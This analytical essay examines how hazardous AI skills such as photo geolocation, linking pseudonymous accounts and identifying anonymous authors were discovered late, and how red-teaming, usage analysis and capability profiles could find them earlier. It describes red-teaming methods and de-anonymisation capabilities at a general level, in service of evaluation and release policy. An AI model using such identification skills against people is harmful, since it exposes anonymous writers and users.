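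1. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats.
3. Another model grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges two remaining risks. Personal details might get through if several safeguards fail in the same way. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

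The rule that removes small groups also hides rare uses. If users ask who wrote an unsigned text in one of every 100,000 chats, Clio would have to process about 5 million chats to find 50 such requests. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 would reduce this to 1 million, but would weaken privacy protection. Clio will therefore probably miss the first person to discover a skill.

A summary may also show what users ask for without showing whether the model can do it. If Clio shows that thousands of users ask where photos were taken, the developer still has to test the model on photos from known places to learn how accurate it is, but it can now run that test before the next release. Developers don't get this information when people run downloaded models on their own computers.

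### Would these methods have found the known skills?

Nobody has gone back and tried these methods on the models as they were before release. The judgements in this table are inferences from how each method works and how people found each skill:

| Method | Photo geolocation | Account linking | Author identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests invented by a model | Not in the text-only version; it needed photos with known locations | Unlikely; it needed web access, many steps and accounts with known owners | Unlikely; it needed private texts by well-published people |
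| Open-ended red-teaming | Probably, if testers tried their own photos | Possibly, with weeks to build a scaffold | Probably, if the testers included well-published writers |
| Private tests, with early access | Yes, with a few dozen unpublished photos | Possibly, if volunteers supplied their own pseudonymous accounts | Yes, if people like Piper had taken part |
| Staged release | Probably, with thousands of ordinary users | Unlikely, unless someone set out to build the system | Possibly, depending on who was in the group |
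| Analysis of real use | The request, probably; the accuracy, no | Unlikely, because each step looks harmless | Unlikely until many people tried it |

Geolocation was the easiest to find, because OpenAI already knew of the danger and a few testers could have measured the skill in an afternoon with photos from their phones.

Author identification would also have taken little effort to find, but only with the right people. Piper already had her test, so if Anthropic had given her access to Opus 4.7 a week early, the company would probably have learned about the skill before release.

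Finding the account-linking skill would have taken a small research project, because no single prompt reveals the whole skill. A developer could have had an agent try to identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts provided by 100 volunteers. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid, the computing would have cost $100 to $400. Most of the expense would have been the weeks of work needed to build the agent. The developer would also have had to suspect that such an agent might work, so account linking is the skill for which open-ended searching is least likely to replace a specific threat model.

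### Recognising that a find is harmful

Automated searches, like human testers, can find a hazardous skill without flagging it as hazardous. Lu and colleagues' system keeps tasks because they are new, whether or not they are harmful, so someone still has to ask who could use each skill against another person.

A model could do the first round of sorting. Suppose 5 of the 1,330 tasks involved hazardous skills, and a model flagged 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 70 tasks, including 4 of the 5 hazardous ones, and a person could check all 70 in a day. These rates are invented, and a model might do worse on a kind of harm that nobody has described before.

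Research on AI agents gives a reason for caution about relying on models to notice unexpected dangers. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed ready-made solutions where agents would come across them during a task. On one set of tasks, agents found the solution in more than 90% of runs but used it in at most 6.3%. Spotting a danger is different from spotting a useful shortcut, but both require the model to recognize why something unexpected matters.

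### Publishing what a search finds

A successful search produces a list of things a model can do, some of which may be useful to attackers. Lu and colleagues published all their code and logs, which did little harm because the findings were riddles and arithmetic mistakes. *ProbeLLM* instead recommends publishing summaries of the failures rather than the most damaging prompts, and limiting such search tools to authorised testing.

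Withholding the prompts protects people best when the skill is hard to reproduce, as with account linking. Author identification takes only a short question, so anyone who hears that the skill exists knows how to use it. The developer could privately warn likely targets first, but for this skill those targets include almost everyone who has published a lot under their own name and sometimes writes anonymously.

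## What the surprises imply for maps of uneven capability

Anyone who finds a new skill in a model has to record it so that others can judge how strong it is and whether earlier models had it. A capability profile does this for many skills at once. For example, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates AI systems on eight broad abilities, such as language, action planning and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings). Each rating comes with a range that probably contains the true value. The profile also shows what share of the test questions required each ability, so readers can see which ratings have the least evidence.

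The systems' profiles had much the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language and semantic memory were among the strongest abilities, and action planning was among the weakest. Despite this similarity, a system's general level is not enough to predict its specific skills. Naming the writer of an unsigned text probably draws on both language and semantic memory, but no one would have known from a high rating for either that Claude could do it.

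### What "jagged frontier" first meant

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) used "jagged technological frontier" to mean the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that seem equally hard but that it can't do. They ran two experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In each, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

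One experiment used 18 product-development tasks that the researchers considered inside the frontier. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. The journal version put the quality gain at about 32%, according to Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

In the other experiment, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be outside the frontier. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet figures correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and consultants tended to trust its answer.

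The original "jagged frontier" described consultants working with a model. Most scores for locating photos or identifying writers are for the model alone, so they measure only part of the hazard. An attacker can correct some of the model's mistakes or be misled by them, as the consultants were.

Other researchers have since used "jagged" more widely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists findings that performance can vary sharply between tasks, fall as models get larger or reason for longer, and collapse as problems get harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in wording or formatting can determine whether a model succeeds. A score is hard to interpret without the model version, reasoning effort, prompt and task difficulty.

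### Scores, dates and blanks

It is safest to read an entry in a profile as the best score anyone has found so far for one model, one skill and one set-up. The score is a lower bound, because someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold.

Some of the best scores are partly luck, though, so keeping only the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a type of puzzle, and ten teams each test it on 20 of them. The best of the ten results will average about 57%, even if no team used a better method. Before entering a new best score, whoever maintains the profile should have someone repeat the set-up that produced it on new puzzles.

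Each entry also needs a date. In 2024 and 2025, researchers found that asking a language model was an unreliable way to tell whether an AI had written a text. By late 2026, Desai and colleagues found that leading models did this about as well as specialised detectors. The earlier results were not wrong, but a profile that listed them without a date would now mislead readers.

A blank in a profile means that nobody has tested the skill. The profile should mark failed tests and refusals differently from blanks and from each other. Fable, for example, refused far more often through Claude Code than through the API, so a tester who used only Claude Code and counted refusals as failures would have underrated it.

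Inferring a model's ability on an untested skill from its performance on similar skills is also risky, because capability is uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls the pattern "easy to observe and hard to explain", since researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires inside a large system. The study used a small artificial task in which one calculation was a prerequisite for another. The network learned the prerequisite unevenly, which explained part of its failures on the later calculation. Nobody has a list of such dependencies for a commercial model, so a low score on one skill is weak evidence about a similar one.

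### A worked entry for author identification

An entry based on the largest test of author identification could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, at its default high reasoning effort |
| Task | Name the person who wrote one anonymous peer review |
| Set-up | One prompt per review, through the API, with no web search, list of names or writing samples |
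| Writers covered | 3,342 machine-learning researchers, who wrote 15,136 reviews for ICML 2020 |
| Score | 55.4% of reviews, or 50.1% if the name has to match exactly |
| Known failures | No correct names for reviewers whom Fable rated as completely unfamiliar |
| Not covered | Web search, several reviews by one person, or reviewers who disguise their style |
| Date and source | Desai and colleagues, November 2026 |
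| Can others check it? | Not directly, because the reviews are confidential |

The score of 55.4% is a lower bound for these reviews, but not for other people's writing, such as Reddit comments, on which Fable did much worse.

Even "peer review" is too broad a category for a single entry in a capability map. In the smaller private collection, Fable named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which were much shorter. An entry that gave only the combined score of 56% would not show this difference.

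The entry should also say how many tries the score allows. When Desai and colleagues ran the same Reddit comments through Fable five times, it was right about 30% of the time in each run and right at least once for 36.8% of the comments. The second figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct name.

### Similar general scores, different skills

Desai and colleagues also tested the models on three related skills: telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text's prose, telling which of them came up with its ideas, and naming the company whose model wrote an AI text. The table gives the percentage each model got right:

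| Model | Human or AI prose | Human or AI ideas | Company behind AI text | ICML reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 59.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3 | 87.0 | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4 | 90.0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1 | 72.9 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

The four commercial models perform about the same at recognising AI prose, but Fable named about two and a half times as many reviewers as Sol. Sol did better than Opus and Argon at judging who had the ideas, yet named far fewer reviewers than either. No single measure of general ability could rank the models correctly on both of these skills.

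Showing that the models were equally capable overall is harder. The prose scores are not evidence of it, because all four commercial models were close to perfect on three of the four kinds of text, leaving little room for differences. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, published a ranking in early September 2026, before any of these five models came out. Among the earlier models it ranked, Fable 5.1 scored 53, GPT-5.6 Sol 47 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36. If the newer models kept roughly those distances, part of Fable's lead over Sol reflects general ability, and DeepSeek's low score is unsurprising. Fable also ran at a higher effort setting than Sol.

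Kelsey Piper's test in April offers a closer match in general ability. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the same company's scores as of June 2026: 57.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56.8 for GPT-5.4. In Piper's test, Claude named her as the writer of all five texts and ChatGPT named her for two. Gemini named her for none of the three texts for which she reported its answer. But she did not say which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini she used, and five texts by one person are a very small sample.

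The ICML test has thousands of texts but uncertain general scores, while Piper's has few texts but more certain general scores. Together with the reversal between Sol and its rivals, the two tests make it likely that models of similar general ability can differ widely on one narrow skill. A tester who found in April that Gemini couldn't identify writers would have been wrong to record the same result for Claude.

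### Did the skills jump, or did people notice late?

A skill may surprise people either because the latest model is the first to have it or because earlier models had it and few people had noticed.

Geolocation looks mostly like an existing skill that people noticed late, and o3 largely made it more convenient to use. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025) relayed TechCrunch's finding that the older GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". In February 2025, two months before o3 came out, Jay and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 named the right country for 82.6% of their Street View images. After three views of a scene, their best agent also had a smaller error than the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, although the players' figures came from another study.

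The case for a jump is stronger for author identification. Piper wrote that earlier models had generally failed her test, and FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was the first to get every answer right.

However, that standard is strict, and requiring every part to be right can make fairly steady progress look like a leap, as with GPT-3's three-digit sums. ChatGPT's two correct answers suggest that the skill was already partly there. Piper's article in The Argument gives the previous Claude's answer for only one text, so it doesn't show how far behind that model was.

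Naming one person is an all-or-nothing test. Suppose a model can narrow the possible writers to 50 equally likely people, and later models narrow them to 10 and then to 2. The chance of naming the right one rises from 2% to 10% to 50%. Each later model shortens the list by a factor of five, but most users would notice only the last improvement.

Researchers have argued for years about such effects, which they call emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues noted that the concept was still under considerable debate, citing a paper from that year by Schaeffer and colleagues.

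In a later example, Desai and colleagues ran their tests for AI writing on 72 models from the previous two years, using the same texts for each. GPT-4o correctly judged both the prose and the ideas of 27% of the texts, GPT-5.2 59% and Fable 91%. On prose alone, they scored 55%, 75% and 94%, where guessing would give about 50%. Across the 61 models with a general score from the research group Epoch AI, accuracy on this task closely followed that score (correlation 0.94). A skill can therefore go from little better than guessing to nearly perfect in about two years while following the general trend.

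That trend has also become steeper. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the previous two. Larger gains from one model to the next are now normal, so a big improvement in one skill may need no special explanation.

Even if a skill appears to jump only because the scoring is strict, a model's steady improvement can suddenly increase the danger to a person. For example, an anonymous reviewer may be fairly safe while a model can only narrow the search to ten people, but is exposed once the model can pick out the right one.

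On this evidence, models probably already had some ability to identify authors and quickly got better at it. A better test would be to give older models the same private texts. Desai and colleagues could still run GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 in their tests for AI writing, so this comparison was possible in late 2026.

### What this means for release decisions

If people have merely noticed a skill late, models already in use have it. Delaying the next model would then prevent little harm, so the developer should first measure the skill in its current models and add safeguards to them. Older results are also useful for forecasting, because the skill has been growing for some time.

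If a skill improves sharply from one model to the next, the old model's low score is weak evidence of what the new one can do. The developer then has to test the version it plans to release, and withholding that version can protect people until another company's model catches up. A staged release also becomes more valuable, because the first group of users might discover a capability that nobody had before.

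A developer can tell which situation it is in by running the same test on the old and new models before release. The answer may depend on who is at risk. Fable named the writers of nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5 did, but its lead on the ICML reviews was less than seven percentage points. Delaying Fable would have protected a large share of the Reddit users it could identify, but relatively few of the reviewers, because Opus 5.5 could already name the writers of nearly half the reviews.

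This comparison covers only one developer's models. If a rival's model already does as well, a delay protects fewer people.

### How far a few known cases can take the argument

People remember the skills that turned out to be strong and alarming. If someone tests whether a model can identify a person from a photo of their handwriting and the model fails, the result will probably never make the news. The known cases therefore don't show how many tests found nothing.

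In a post that SFist reproduced, Piper wrote that she had "a bunch of secret AI benchmarks I only reveal when they fall". Keeping the tests secret is a sensible way to protect them, but the public sees only the ones that models have passed and cannot tell how many they still fail.

Reports from people who repeat a test have a similar problem. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reported that Claude reliably named him even though he considered himself one of the most minor internet personalities. That success was in the headline, but the difficulty appeared only in the comments of an online discussion of the same title, where one commenter reported that Claude got the answer at once when told that the text was British but did not pick up on this otherwise.

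Selection can also hide dangerous skills. A criminal who finds a profitable use for a model has good reason to keep it secret. Skills are also more likely to become known when users can easily check the results, such as where a holiday photo was taken. The known cases could therefore make hazardous skills seem more or less common than they are.

One well-tested example is enough to show that a model can have a hazardous skill its launch documents did not mention, but a few examples cannot show that most new models have one, or that sudden jumps in skill are more common than late discovery of existing skills. Similarly, the consultants' experiment shows that tasks outside the frontier exist, but not what share of a consultant's work they make up, because the researchers deliberately chose such a task.

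To estimate how common hazardous skills are, testers would have to choose the skills before seeing any results and publish every result, including the failures. Suppose they picked 60 skills at random from a long list and found that a model was dangerously good at three. The best estimate for the whole list would be 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The estimate would still leave out skills that nobody had thought to list.
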